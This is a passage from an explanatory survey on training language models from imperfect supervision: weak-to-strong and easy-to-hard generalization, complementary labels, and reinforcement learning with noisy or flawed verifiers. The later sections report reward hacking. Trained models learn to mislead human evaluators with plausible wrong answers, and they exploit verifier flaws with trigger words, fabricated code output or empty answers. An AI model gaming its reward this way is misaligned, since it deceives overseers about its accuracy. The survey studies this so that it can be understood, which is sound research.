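An input is inconsistent if the student gives any of its neighbours a different answer. The limit holds if q, the student's disagreement with the labels and the share of inconsistent inputs are all small enough. If the supervisor mislabels 20 per cent of a class, c is 0.9, and a fully consistent student disagrees with 15 per cent of the labels, the student's true error is at most 0.15 − 0.07, or 8 per cent. This effect is *label correction*, which Lang and colleagues call pseudolabel correction.

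Their other effect is *coverage expansion*, in which the student does well on inputs that the supervisor left unlabelled. Here the unlabelled inputs need enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. For a fully consistent student that fits the weak labels well,

error on unlabelled inputs ≤ the larger of q and (disagreement − cα) / ( c(1 − 2α) )

With 12 per cent disagreement, α at 0.1, c at 0.9 and a small q, the limit is about 4 per cent.

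To test the theory, Lang and colleagues used the crude rule's labels for IMDb film reviews to train a linear classifier on representations from SentenceBERT, a frozen language model. They estimated c by sampling paraphrases from language models. The limits in the table come from tighter versions of the formulas, and the student's errors are the worst of five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
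|---|---|---|
| Rule's error on reviews it labelled | 11% | 33% |
| Estimated c for label correction | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Predicted limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |
| Predicted limit on unlabelled reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Student's error on unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones, as the limits had allowed. It also did much better than guessing on reviews the rule had not labelled.

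Unlike the theorems about misfit, these results don't require a linear student or a convex set, so in principle they could cover a finetuned language model. But the experiment used a linear classifier. To estimate c, Lang and colleagues also needed correct labels to separate the supervisor's good labels from its bad ones. Checking every relevant set was impractical, so they examined sets that came from repeated training runs and may have missed one with a lower c. They do relax the unrealistic requirement that the student be completely consistent. A student can qualify if it gives most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours, provided the data satisfy a stricter version of expansion.

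Expansion also shows why the earlier error about induction proofs is so hard to remove. If a proof omits the first case, its paraphrases omit it too, so a supervisor who accepts all such proofs mislabels the paraphrases as well. The mislabelled proofs then have no correctly labelled neighbours among the paraphrases, so c is close to zero and the theorem does not guarantee any correction.

### What unlabelled data can't reveal

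All these results depend on facts that the developer can't tell from the weak labels, such as whether the student can represent the truth or which labels are wrong. Li and Cai's pair of indistinguishable situations, mentioned earlier, is simple enough to work through by hand.

Each input has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. One supervisor labels each input 2u + z + v, and another labels it −2u + z − v. In one possible world the correct answer is ½u + v, and in the other it is −(½u + v).

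A student of supervisor 1 learns 2u + z, because it has no access to v, which averages to zero. If the correct answer is ½u + v, the supervisor is wrong by 1.5u + z. The features are independent and their squares always equal 1, so the supervisor's mean squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The student is wrong by 1.5u + z − v, so its mean squared error is 4.25. The same method gives the other column.

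| | Correct answer is ½u + v | Correct answer is −(½u + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

For supervisor 2 the columns are reversed. The inputs, both sets of labels, the trained students and the misfit of 1 are the same in both worlds. A developer who has only these can't tell whether training the student will help or hurt. Any procedure for deciding must be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The best weights for combining the supervisors also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8.

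Comparing the supervisors doesn't help, because any error they share cancels out when a developer subtracts one label from the other. In this example, the average of the two labels is z, which is what the supervisors agree on. But z is not part of the correct answer in either world, so their agreement is entirely a shared error. Two teachers who both overrate long essays would likewise agree because they make the same mistake.

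These are admittedly poor supervisors, since a student that ignored them and always answered 0 would have an error of only 1.25 in either world. The example proves that unlabelled data can't always settle the matter, but it doesn't show how often real supervisors are this misleading.

A developer with outside knowledge of the exact mathematical rule that produced each supervisor from the truth can recover part of the truth from the labels, sometimes enough to choose between supervisors. Such rules exist for simple statistical models, but no one could write one down for a human supervisor. Li and Cai also note that unlabelled data can't confirm assumptions about these rules.

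### How many clean labels are needed

A few *clean labels*, meaning labels known to be correct, can settle what unlimited unlabelled data can't. In the example, the gain from supervisor 1 is

gain = 1 − 2 × average of (correct answer × v)

A developer can compute v for any input by subtracting the student's prediction from the supervisor's label. The only unknown is the correct answer. In one world the product of the correct answer and v is always 0.5 or 1.5, and in the other it is always −0.5 or −1.5. If these are the only two possible worlds, one clean label is enough to tell them apart.

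Usually the truth could be almost anything, and the developer has to estimate the average from a random sample. Suppose there are m supervisors and the developer wants every estimated gain to be within γ of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. Li and Cai's bound implies that it is enough to have

n ≥ 8τ² ln(2m/δ) / γ²

clean labels, where τ measures how much the products vary from one input to the next. With τ at 1, γ at 0.5 and δ at 0.05, ten supervisors require about 190 clean labels and a hundred supervisors about 265. The same labels serve for all the supervisors, so the number grows slowly.

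Finding the best mixture of supervisors can take more. On average, the chosen mixture leaves the student with an error above that of the best mixture by at most

B(m − 1) / n

where B is an upper limit on the mean squared size of a clean label, whatever the input. In the two-supervisor example B is 2.25, so 45 clean labels keep the expected excess to 0.05 or less. Ten supervisors with the same B would require 405. Neither formula includes the size of the student's representation, so in this theory a larger student doesn't by itself require more clean labels.

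With enough clean labels, training the student on them directly may work better than weak supervision. Li and Cai estimate how many labels this takes when the data follow a normal distribution. Suppose the labels have a noise variance of 1, the task has an effective dimension of 500, and there are five supervisors. If the best mixture leaves the student's error 0.5 above the lowest it could reach, weak supervision stops being better at about 1,000 clean labels.

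A few hundred labels from a reliable judge are cheap for film reviews but would be very expensive for research-level proofs. The numbers also apply only to squared error and to linear learners whose settings don't depend on the labels. Li and Cai have not shown that the numbers hold for a fully finetuned language model.

### A student that can fit every error

If a student can represent every function and training finds the best fit to the weak labels, the student reproduces those labels exactly and the misfit is zero. Charikar and colleagues' theorem then guarantees only that the student is no worse than its supervisor, and Yao and colleagues' bound rules out any gain. Lang and colleagues' theorem does not predict a gain either, because where expansion holds, a student that copies every wrong label must give different answers to many similar inputs.

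A large language model can fit almost any finite set of labels, yet Burns and colleagues found that finetuned models usually outperformed their supervisors and that larger models copied fewer errors. A strict inability to represent the errors therefore can't fully explain these results. Limited data and knowledge from pretraining can also keep a student from copying all of its supervisor's errors. Most of the theory also assumes that the model's internal representation is fixed, but full finetuning changes it. A developer could satisfy that assumption by freezing the model and training only a linear layer, but would lose any benefit of full finetuning.

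Keeping a student from fitting its supervisor's labels perfectly helps only when it counteracts the supervisor's error. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that can represent any answer but halves every label it receives. If the correct answer is 1 and the supervisor's label is 2, the student answers 1 and has no error. If the supervisor's label is also 1, the student answers ½ and does worse than its supervisor.

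Yao and colleagues tested what happens when the restraint weakens. They used small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to teach larger ones which of two responses people considered more harmless. The supervisor labelled 4,000 comparisons for training. As the students made more passes over these labels, their accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors. The largest GPT-2 model finished below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95 per cent. A perfect copy would have matched the supervisor's score, so this student must have added errors of its own to those it copied.

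## Learning from labels that cover only part of the task

A supervisor who can't judge every answer can leave some unlabelled. A mathematician might label only the proofs that are short enough to check properly. A heart specialist might report only that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease. Every label could then be true, but the student has to generalize to the cases the supervisor skipped.

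### Why missing labels differ from wrong ones

In the earlier example, a supervisor approved 200 invalid induction proofs, so a faulty rule fitted the labels better than the correct one. Suppose the supervisor skips those 200 proofs and labels the other 800 correctly. Both rules now fit every label, so which one the student learns depends on things like its pretraining. Correctly labelling just one of the skipped proofs would make the correct rule fit better, whereas one correct label would do little to offset 200 wrong ones.

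In this situation, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, the inputs change between training and use, but the right answer to each input stays the same. If the labelled cases are easy and the student also does well on hard ones, researchers call the result *easy-to-hard generalization*. The coverage theory described earlier guarantees this only if the unlabelled cases have enough labelled neighbours, and a 40-page proof may have few neighbours among one-page proofs.

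### Easy chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalization in an appendix to their weak-to-strong paper. They used chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates both players and puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between them. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,200 would solve about 1 per cent of puzzles rated 2,000.

The researchers finetuned models from the GPT-4 family on the correct first moves of easy puzzles, usually 50,000 of them. The rating cutoff for "easy" varied from 800 to 1,300. The finetuned models beat the same models without finetuning on average across test puzzles of all ratings. The improvement extended somewhat beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2,000 or more, the finetuned models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

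The ratings are an imperfect measure of how hard the puzzles were for the models. They describe how hard it is for people to find a puzzle's whole sequence of moves, and the models had to find only the first move.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that reliably got it right. They kept the number of training examples fixed and used only correct labels, yet accuracy generally fell as they excluded more of the hard examples. Still, large models often did well after training on easy examples alone.

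### Early positive results

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, were more optimistic. They gave open models easy examples and tested them on hard questions. In one comparison the easy questions were high-school science and the hard ones college science. In another, the easy maths problems took two or three steps and the hard ones six to eleven. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR), with every score taken on the hard questions:

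SGR = (score with easy data − score with no data) / (score with hard data − score with no data)

If a model scores 50 per cent with no data, 58 with easy data and 60 with hard data, the SGR is 8/10, or 80 per cent. A loss like the one on the hardest chess puzzles would show up in SGR but not in PGR.

The supervision gap recovered (SGR) was usually between 70 and 100 per cent. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model gained in pretraining, however difficult that knowledge is. This is plausible because one of their methods only put about ten examples in the model's prompt, and ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics.

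Hase and colleagues also argue that a developer who cares about hard questions may do better to collect easy data, because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes. They note that people with or working towards a doctorate get as many as 40 per cent of some specialised physics problems wrong. In their tests, easy data could beat hard data when it was more plentiful or had more accurate labels. They warn that the benefit may decline once the gap in difficulty is large enough.

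Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition problems from the MATH dataset, which has five levels of difficulty. A 34-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from levels 1 to 3 solved 32.2 per cent of test problems from all five levels, compared with 35.4 per cent when trained on solutions from every level. These overall figures understate the loss on harder problems, because only about 55 per cent of the problems are from levels 4 and 5. If the whole loss fell on those, it would be about 6 points there.

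Sun and colleagues got better results by training a separate evaluator on the easy problems to judge both the individual steps of a solution and the final answer. The 34-billion-parameter model then wrote 1,024 solutions to each test problem, and the evaluator's scores helped choose among them. This raised accuracy to 52.5 per cent, compared with at most 46.0 per cent for a simple majority vote among 256 solutions from a model trained on the same easy levels.

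Sun and colleagues' explanation is that evaluating is easier than generating, so the ability to evaluate may carry over further from easy problems to hard ones. Judging single steps probably helps too, because solutions to hard problems contain many steps like those in easy ones. The method requires no human judgments on hard problems, but they explicitly assume that the human supervision on easy problems is good.

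### Mixed results since 2025

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They gathered the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks, and used them to estimate a difficulty β for every question and an ability θ for every model:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

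A model has a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73 per cent chance if the question is one unit easier.

The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty. They finetuned seven models on each bin separately and tested them on the other nine. The models improved most on bins close in difficulty to the training bin. On more distant bins they improved less, and sometimes did worse than before finetuning. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, training on the easiest bin helped with neighbouring bins, but performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the range.

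Several features of this experiment made large gains unlikely. The bins were small, with only 117 questions each for the science benchmark ARC. The models had already learned to follow instructions, so there may have been less ability left for easy examples to bring out. On ARC, training on any bin barely changed performance on the others, even those closest in difficulty, so the difficulty gap can't fully explain the small gains.

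The training method may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes models trained on small procedural tasks, such as short plans, and tested on larger ones. Every training method in the study helped except plain supervised finetuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. The benefit almost disappeared when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. Labelled and unlabelled cases can therefore differ in ways that matter more than difficulty.

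Two other studies looked at the mixture of training data. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models wrote their own answers to maths problems and learned from a teacher model's feedback. Students trained only on grade-school problems, or only on very hard ones, generally did worse than those trained on a broad range. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) covers a narrower task, translating specialist terms. With the same amount of data, accuracy was 78.7 per cent after training on easy examples and 89.9 per cent after training on hard ones. A mixture in which only a quarter of the examples were hard produced 71 per cent of that gain. If this holds for other tasks, a supervisor who can label even a few hard cases should do so.

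### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

The studies disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty for language models and found that it is only weakly related to human measures. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one maths benchmark and −0.08 on another.

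A question that requires years of study is hard for most people, but a model may have read the answer many times in pretraining. Models can struggle to count things, which people find easy. A long question takes a person more effort to read, but Burns and colleagues noticed that the extra context may make the question easier for a small model.

Which cases get labels depends on how difficult people find them. A weak correlation between human and model difficulty helps, because the questions people can label will then include many that models find hard, so the student will practise on a wide range. This may be why Hase and colleagues saw so little loss in performance. But it is unclear whether the correlation is also weak for problems that no person can solve. If those are also the hardest for models, the results of Kordi and colleagues are the better guide.

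Easy cases can also fail to show which property the student should learn. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on a model's internal representations of simple statements that compare two numbers. They used it to judge harder material, including political statements from a fact-checking website. When they asked whether the statements were factually correct, the classifier's answers matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than they matched the facts. The number comparisons involve no politics, so training on them did not teach the classifier to ignore political leaning.

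### Experts who can only rule answers out

A supervisor's knowledge can also be limited to one part of a field. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama consider questions that no single specialist can answer. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still know that it isn't cardiovascular. The researchers call a label that identifies one wrong option a *complementary label*.

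Such labels are enough to estimate a model's accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose each question has K options, the model's accuracy is A, and the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. If the model is right, the expert never excludes its answer. If the model is wrong, the expert excludes its answer with probability 1/(K − 1). The share r of questions on which the expert excludes the model's answer is therefore

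r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

If each question has four options and the experts exclude the model's answer 10 per cent of the time, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70 per cent.

To make each wrong category equally likely to be ruled out, the developer picks one of the K specialists at random for each question and asks them whether the answer belongs to their category. A "no" gives a complementary label, and a "yes" gives the full answer.

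Complementary labels contain less information than ordinary labels, so the developer needs more of them. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, the developer needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary ones, where K is the number of answer options and A is the model's accuracy. If the model is 70 per cent accurate, the developer needs about 3.9 times as many labels with four options and 12.4 times as many with ten. If the model is 20 per cent accurate and there are 16 options, the developer needs 71 times as many.

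Yin and colleagues tested the method with small OpenAI models on four benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the model's accuracy on the full set of questions was 78.0 per cent. Three samples of 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 77.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining ordinary labels with nine times as many complementary ones gave an estimate of 78.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, slightly lower than the 1.7 for ordinary labels alone.

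The researchers also used complementary labels to guide an automatic search for good *workflows*, which are sequences of model calls that produce an answer. The search found workflows that beat several hand-designed ones on science, maths and medical questions. This is evidence that the labels help improve a system, though in each case the researchers reported the better of two versions of the score.

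No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the complementary labels from answer keys, so every label ruled out an answer that was wrong, and the wrong answers were sampled evenly. The results confirm the mathematics but don't show how well real experts would do.

### When exclusions are uneven

Experts who choose for themselves which option to exclude might pick the most obviously wrong one, which a good model rarely chooses, or a tempting wrong one that models often choose. The table shows the effect on a model that is 70 per cent accurate on four-option questions.

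| How often experts exclude the model's answer when it is wrong | Share of all answers excluded | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (they exclude obvious errors) | 3% | 91% |
| 33% (they exclude evenly) | 10% | 70% |
| 60% (they exclude tempting errors) | 18% | 46% |

Uneven exclusion can also make the less accurate of two models look better. If experts exclude only 10 per cent of the mistakes of a 60 per cent accurate model, its estimated accuracy is 88 per cent. It would then look better than a 70 per cent accurate model whose mistakes experts exclude evenly. A search guided by these estimates would favour systems whose mistakes experts tend not to exclude.

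Yin and colleagues acknowledge that uneven exclusion biases the estimate, but didn't test this. Choosing the specialist at random prevents this bias only if every specialist answers. If cancer specialists often reply that they aren't sure and the developer drops those questions, the experts will exclude cancer less often than other options.

### Knowing which cases to judge

Labelling only easy cases and ruling out answers both require supervisors to know the limits of their own judgement. The supervisor who approves incomplete induction proofs doesn't find them hard, so they would still label these proofs if told to skip difficult ones. The same systematic error would then appear in labels that the developer believes are correct. The experts who made mistakes in the FrontierMath problems were presumably confident too. Filtering labels by the supervisor's confidence would not remove such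 mistakes.

A developer could instead choose the easy cases by an outside measure, such as length or grade level. But Kordi and colleagues found that the human measures of difficulty don't consistently agree even with one another.

A specialist can also be wrong about what lies outside their field. Suppose each specialist fails to recognise 10 per cent of the cases in their category and makes no other mistakes. With four options, the estimated accuracy of a model that is really 70 per cent accurate falls to about 64 per cent, because specialists sometimes exclude correct answers. Some problems don't belong to any one field. Yin and colleagues suggest asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a bug comes from their part. If the bug lies in how two parts interact, all the engineers might say no.

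The student's confidence also doesn't reliably show where the supervisor's knowledge stopped being useful. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, which have no agreed answer. They wanted confident scores for the maths and intermediate ones for the opinions. Every method that used easy labels or no labels gave scores about as confident for the opinions as for the maths. They didn't test full finetuning, which might do better.

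A developer can partly check for these problems by holding back the hardest cases the supervisor can judge, training on the rest, and testing on those held back. In the chess experiment, a developer with labels for puzzles rated up to 1,500 could have trained on those below 1,200 and seen an improvement on the others. But that test would not have shown that the improvement disappears at 2,000.

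## Reinforcement learning on verdicts that can be wrong

In most of the experiments so far, the supervisor judged a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers, a verifier judges them, and training makes the accepted kinds of answer more common. The verifier's error rate can change during training even if the verifier stays the same, because the model's answers change.

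### How errors enter the reward

Suppose the verifier gives a reward of 1 when it accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects one. As before, let p be the share of answers that are correct, and let t and f be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the verifier accepts (a and b in the earlier formula). Correct answers contribute pt to the average reward and wrong answers contribute (1 − p)f, so

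expected reward = pt + (1 − p)f = f + (t − f)p

For the lenient judge from earlier, with t at 0.95 and f at 0.40, the expected reward is 0.40 + 0.55p. If the model raises p from 0.3 to 0.4, its expected reward rises by 0.055, compared with 0.1 under a perfect verifier. As long as t and f are fixed and t is larger, the model can raise its expected reward only by getting more answers right. If t equals f, accuracy doesn't affect the expected reward, and if f is larger, mistakes earn more reward on average than correct answers.

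But f is an average over the wrong answers the model actually writes. Suppose some of them are obviously wrong and others are plausible, and the verifier treats the two kinds differently.

| Kind of answer | Verifier accepts | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| Obviously wrong | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Plausible but wrong | 90% | 10% | 50% |
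| Expected reward | | 0.605 | 0.84 |

The reward rises by more than a third while accuracy falls by 10 points, even though the verifier accepts correct answers more often than either kind of wrong one. A model that could solve every problem would therefore get the highest reward by solving them, but a model that can't solve a problem still gains 0.8 by making its wrong answer plausible. If the habits that make wrong answers plausible also turn some correct answers into wrong ones, p falls.

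Over the same period, f rises from 26 to 77 per cent. A developer who measured f before training and used that value to estimate accuracy from the final reward would get (0.84 − 0.26)/0.69, or 84 per cent, when only 40 per cent of the answers are correct.

### Optimising against a reward model

Researchers first measured this effect in language models with RLHF, where a reward model acts as the verifier. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained other reward models on its labels and optimised language models against those. The gold-standard model let them measure the true reward throughout optimisation. Eventually, further optimisation lowered the true reward, an effect they called *overoptimisation*.

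*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula from this line of work as

true reward = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true reward rises to about 1.36 when d is 2.7, then falls, and is back to zero when d is 7.4. The 2024 paper found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. There, GPT-4's preferences served as the measure of true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

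As with early stopping on weak labels, a developer can't find the peak without knowing the truth, which another model supplied in these experiments.

### When people are the judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's verdicts get worse in the same way. They used models with about 7 billion parameters. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote Python solutions to difficult problems. Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

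For the reading task, the researchers trained two reward models, one on people's evaluations of that task and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
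| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely rose. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate rose by much more than their approval. If the model's accuracy stayed about the same, the evaluators must also have rejected more of its correct answers.

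The evaluators didn't put in less effort, since readers used the full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, although the programming result is statistically borderline because it comes from only 10 people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

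A program earned the programming reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem, not by getting good human ratings. The reward used simple tests because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few of them. It correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.59 compared with 0.63). The experiment doesn't show how evaluators with more time or expertise would have done.

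### Random errors in automatic verdicts

For mathematics and code, developers often use a program as the verifier. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), it compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code on tests. A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and gives each answer an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

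Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the test problems on its first attempt.

| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | t − f | Problems solved after training |
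|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning stopped almost completely when t − f reached zero and reversed when it became negative, as the formula for expected reward predicts. Rad and colleagues also predict that when t − f is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. Their experiments can't confirm this because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after two passes through the data. If developers penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, however, Rad and colleagues predict that its final accuracy depends on t − f, so more training would not close the gap.

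With t − f at 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. The theory suggests that this depends on how accurate the model already is. With large groups, the average difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer is

(t − f) / √( q(1 − q) )

where q is the expected reward. Suppose one verifier rejects half of all correct answers and another accepts half of all wrong ones, and neither makes other mistakes. Both have a t − f of 0.5. If 10 per cent of the model's answers are correct, the difference in advantage is 2.3 under the first verifier and 1.0 under the second. If 90 per cent are correct, the two numbers swap. False acceptances should therefore do more harm while the model is mostly wrong, as it was throughout this experiment, and false rejections should do more harm once it is mostly right.

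A small group of answers may contain no accepted answer, in which case the model learns nothing from it. If the model writes eight answers per group and each has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, this happens in about two-thirds of groups.

### Errors the model can learn to exploit

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random verifier errors with systematic ones on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could build specific flaws into the verifier and still measure true accuracy. Qwen3 1.7B started at about 21 per cent accuracy and OLMo3 7B at about 16 per cent.

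| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen's accuracy after training | OLMo's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
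| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With random errors at 50 per cent, false rejections harmed OLMo more than false acceptances did, as the formula predicts for a model that is mostly right. They harmed Qwen slightly less than false acceptances did, so the model's accuracy can't fully explain the difference.

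The systematic errors had much clearer effects. A model can avoid a systematic false rejection and still be right, for example by changing its format. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, so Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A systematic false acceptance instead lets the model earn the reward for wrong answers. Once the verifier accepts nearly every answer, all the answers in a group have the same reward, their advantages are zero, and learning stops.

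Accuracy stalls or collapses depending on what else changes when the model learns to trigger the error. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model began its answer with that word and usually still did the sum properly. When it was "python", the model wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse if this average was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative average mostly disappeared during training and did little harm.

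The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, made fewer mistakes at first but produced worse models. A flaw can also have no effect because the model never finds it. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python", and the faulty verifier trained it about as well as a perfect one.

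Real verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. In another study with a language model as judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to give empty answers that the judge accepted.

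Models do not always learn to exploit false acceptances. In a study of faulty software tests, lax tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model had apparently not learned to exploit the tests.

### Why estimates of tolerable noise differ

Two papers from 2026 reach conclusions that appear to conflict. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems. They scored each program by the share of tests it passed, and sometimes reversed the test results for every program in a group. With up to 20 per cent of groups reversed, the model's average score on new problems stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 per cent it reached with correct verdicts. At 30 per cent, it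 was 2 points lower. These numbers are uncertain because they come from only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting. The true loss with 20 per cent of groups reversed could be almost 3 points.

Reversing every result in a group is a mild form of noise. It flips the sign of each advantage, so if it happens to 20 per cent of groups, four groups push the model in the right direction for every one that pushes it in the wrong direction. Reversing the results of individual programs changes which programs in a group look better than others. When Plesner and colleagues did this at a rate of only 10 per cent, the best score fell from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

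They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The model's best score was 87.1 per cent with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached 70.4 per cent early in training and then fell to 65.2, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of actual passes, but a larger share of the smaller judge's approvals were wrong. The comparison used one run per judge, so it can't isolate the cause.

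Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys instead of reversed verdicts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on keys that included the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10 per cent of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were.

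A wrong key is more harmful than a random reversal because it rewards the same wrong answer every time the problem comes up. The wrong keys were also answers the model already tended to give, and it earned an average reward 149 per cent higher with entirely wrong keys than with correct ones. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so their errors tended to cancel out. The two papers therefore agree with each other and with the earlier results on supervised learning from random and systematic errors.

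Zhu and Kang also explain why an earlier study found that entirely wrong keys did little harm. At least 16 per cent of its supposedly wrong keys were correct, because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker missed an equivalent form. To test ordinary human mistakes, they examined 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

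Differences between models and training settings explain more of the disagreement. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model scored 72.0 per cent on a maths benchmark after training with reversed rewards on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. A Llama model in that study collapsed when 30 per cent of questions had reversed rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They penalised drift from the starting model and left out clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model. In a short test, adding clipping recovered about 6 points.

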